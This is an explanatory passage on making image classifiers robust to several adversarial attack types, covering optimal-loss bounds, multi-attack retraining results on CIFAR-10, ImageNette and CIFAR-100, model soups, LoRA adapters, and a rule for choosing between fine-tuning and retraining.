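
Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, calculated the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a fixed set of images. They looked for conflicts, where an attacker can turn images from different classes into the same altered image, so no classifier can label them all correctly.

Suppose three equally common images belong to different classes, and an attack can turn any two of them into the same image, but not all three. The best possible accuracy under attack is 50%, which a classifier can reach by giving each of the two possible classes equal probability. If a new attack type can turn all three into the same image, this limit falls to 33%. For larger sets of images, a linear program can compute the limit from a list of which images can be made identical.

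On CIFAR-10, no conflicts occurred at the usual l2 strengths. In a test with three classes, the optimal error stayed near zero at a strength where a network trained with TRADES had an error of about 60%. Larger networks reduced the error slightly at low strengths and not at all at high ones. Current training therefore falls well short of what is possible on those images, but the optimal classifier can memorise them, so its result may not be achievable on new photographs. The calculations covered only l2 attacks, but the method accepts any set of allowed changes. Applying it to l2 and StAdv together would show whether the company's first two attacks conflict.

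More computation has limits, even against familiar attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fits curves that predict robustness from training choices such as network size, data quality and computing budget. The curves level off near 90% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited computation. People also scored about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels. The study's networks beat the previous record by three points with a larger computing budget, and by one point with a network a third of the size and the same budget. Larger budgets still help, but these results don't cover a growing list of attack types.

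In 2025, Dai and colleagues suggested that longer lists may require larger networks, but they didn't test this. Their retraining results show that the kind of attack matters more than the number:

| MAX retraining | l2 and StAdv | with l-infinity added | with ReColor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 35.3% | 37.4% |
| ImageNette | 75.6% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.7% | 19.7% | 18.7% |

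Adding l-infinity lowered union accuracy by 8 to 24 points, whereas adding ReColor changed it little and raised it on two datasets. The CIFAR-10 network trained on four attacks must have at least 37.4% union accuracy on the first three, which is higher than that of the network trained on only those three. The three-attack network was therefore below the limit of its own architecture, so low union accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that a network is too small.

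### Averaging weights and adding modules

Some methods change how a model balances its attacks without training one set of weights on all of them. A model soup is a weighted average of the parameters of several networks:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If a parameter is 0.30 in an l2 network and 0.50 in a StAdv network, its value in a soup with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.38. The networks must share a starting point, since the same parameter can have different functions in networks trained separately. The soup is a single network, so classification takes no extra time.

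Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned copies of a robust CIFAR-10 network on other distance bounds for ten epochs each, then averaged their weights to make a "soup". The best soup had 42.0% union accuracy over l1, l2 and l-infinity, compared with 47.2% for MAX. Soups of models trained on similar attack types sometimes beat the single-attack models on the attacks those models were trained against, but joint training did better than soups on l1 and l-infinity, the most different pair. This suggests that soups may also work poorly for l2 and StAdv, a combination the study didn't test.

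Soups are most useful when the balance needs to change quickly. With three networks and weights in steps of 0.2, there are only 21 mixtures to test, and none needs further training. Croce and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose the mixture for photographs that differed from ImageNet in natural ways. A company with a few captured attacks could try the same, although those photographs were not attacks.

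Adapters are small trainable modules inside a network whose other weights stay fixed. Dai and colleagues propose using them to add capacity during an update. One common form, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA module has 16,000 parameters, or 1.6% of the original million.

The shared modules in the defence-routing method by Wang and colleagues are of this kind, and each new router is a single layer, so the network grows slowly. The network can still forget, because an update also changes the shared modules. To limit forgetting, Wang and colleagues save the most active modules and average their old and new parameters equally. An attacker might also make the system choose the wrong router, so testers need to attack the routing as well as the classifier.

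The company could instead keep a specialist model for each attack, but it would have to maintain them all and choose one for each image. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) argues that this is feasible only for a small number of models, and proposes one network that adapts across a continuous range of threat levels. Covering a range of levels, however, is easier than learning an attack type that nobody had described when the network was built.

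### When to fine-tune and when to retrain

Dai and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning or retraining is better in general. They suggest that a measure of similarity between attacks could help defenders decide, but no such measure has an established threshold. The following rule uses direct tests instead, with cut-offs based on judgement.

1. **Retrain immediately if there is time.** If a full MAX retraining and its tests fit within the grace period, the company should retrain. The ImageNette model would qualify.
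2. **Otherwise, fine-tune first.** The company should deploy the update if it meets the limits on clean and union error. If it misses them but is clearly safer than the current model, it can serve as a stopgap.
3. **Start retraining at the same time if there are warning signs.** These include an update that fails or passes by less than two points, a third update since the last full training, and accuracy below 10% under the new attack before the update. The CIFAR-100 model that started with l2 would qualify.
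4. **Skip retraining if updates keep up.** The CIFAR-10 model that started with l-infinity and used MAX updates scored four points higher than the retrained one. An occasional retraining would still be a useful check.
5. **Replace the fine-tuned model only for a clear gain.** The new model should have at least two points more union accuracy, stay within the clean-error limit and cause few new failures on individual images.

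If the retrained model also fails to meet the limits, the company should try a larger network or a different defence before repeating the same training. Until a model meets them, the company may need to relax its stated tolerances and send more images to human reviewers.

Another attack may appear while retraining is under way. If four attacks a year arrive at random times, the chance of this is about 4% during an 85-hour run and 46% during a 56-day run. For a large model, the company should therefore expect to fine-tune the retrained network soon after it is ready, and should rehearse that update too. The 2025 experiments didn't test fine-tuning a retrained network, since every sequence started from a network trained on one attack.
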